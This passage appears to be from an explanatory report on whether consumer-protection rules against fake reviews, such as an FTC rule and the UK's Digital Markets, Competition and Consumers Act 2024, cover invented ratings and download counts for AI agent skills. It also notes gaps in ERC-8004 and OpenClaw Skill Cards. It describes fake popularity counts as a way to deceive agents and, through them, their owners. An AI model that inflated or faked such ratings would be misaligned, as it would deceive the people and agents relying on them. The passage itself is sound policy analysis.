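The rule's ban on fake consumer reviews covers star ratings without text, so it could apply to invented customer ratings of a skill. It applies less clearly when an agent openly rates another agent, because the review doesn't appear to come from a consumer. The Commission can also act against deceptive practices under its general powers, and might argue that a fake count deceives an agent's owner through the agent. That would extend rules written with human readers in mind.

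A newer British law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, gives platforms more responsibility. Since its consumer rules took effect in April 2025, businesses that publish consumer reviews have had to take reasonable steps to prevent fake ones. The law also covers information derived from reviews, such as average ratings. It too protects consumers, so it is unclear whether it applies to ratings by and for agents.

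Technical standards do not yet ensure that reviews and popularity counts are genuine. ERC-8004 warns of Sybil accounts but leaves each user to decide which reviewers to trust. OpenClaw says that Skill Cards state a skill's publisher, abilities, scan results and origin, but mentions no check on whether the downloads or stars are genuine.
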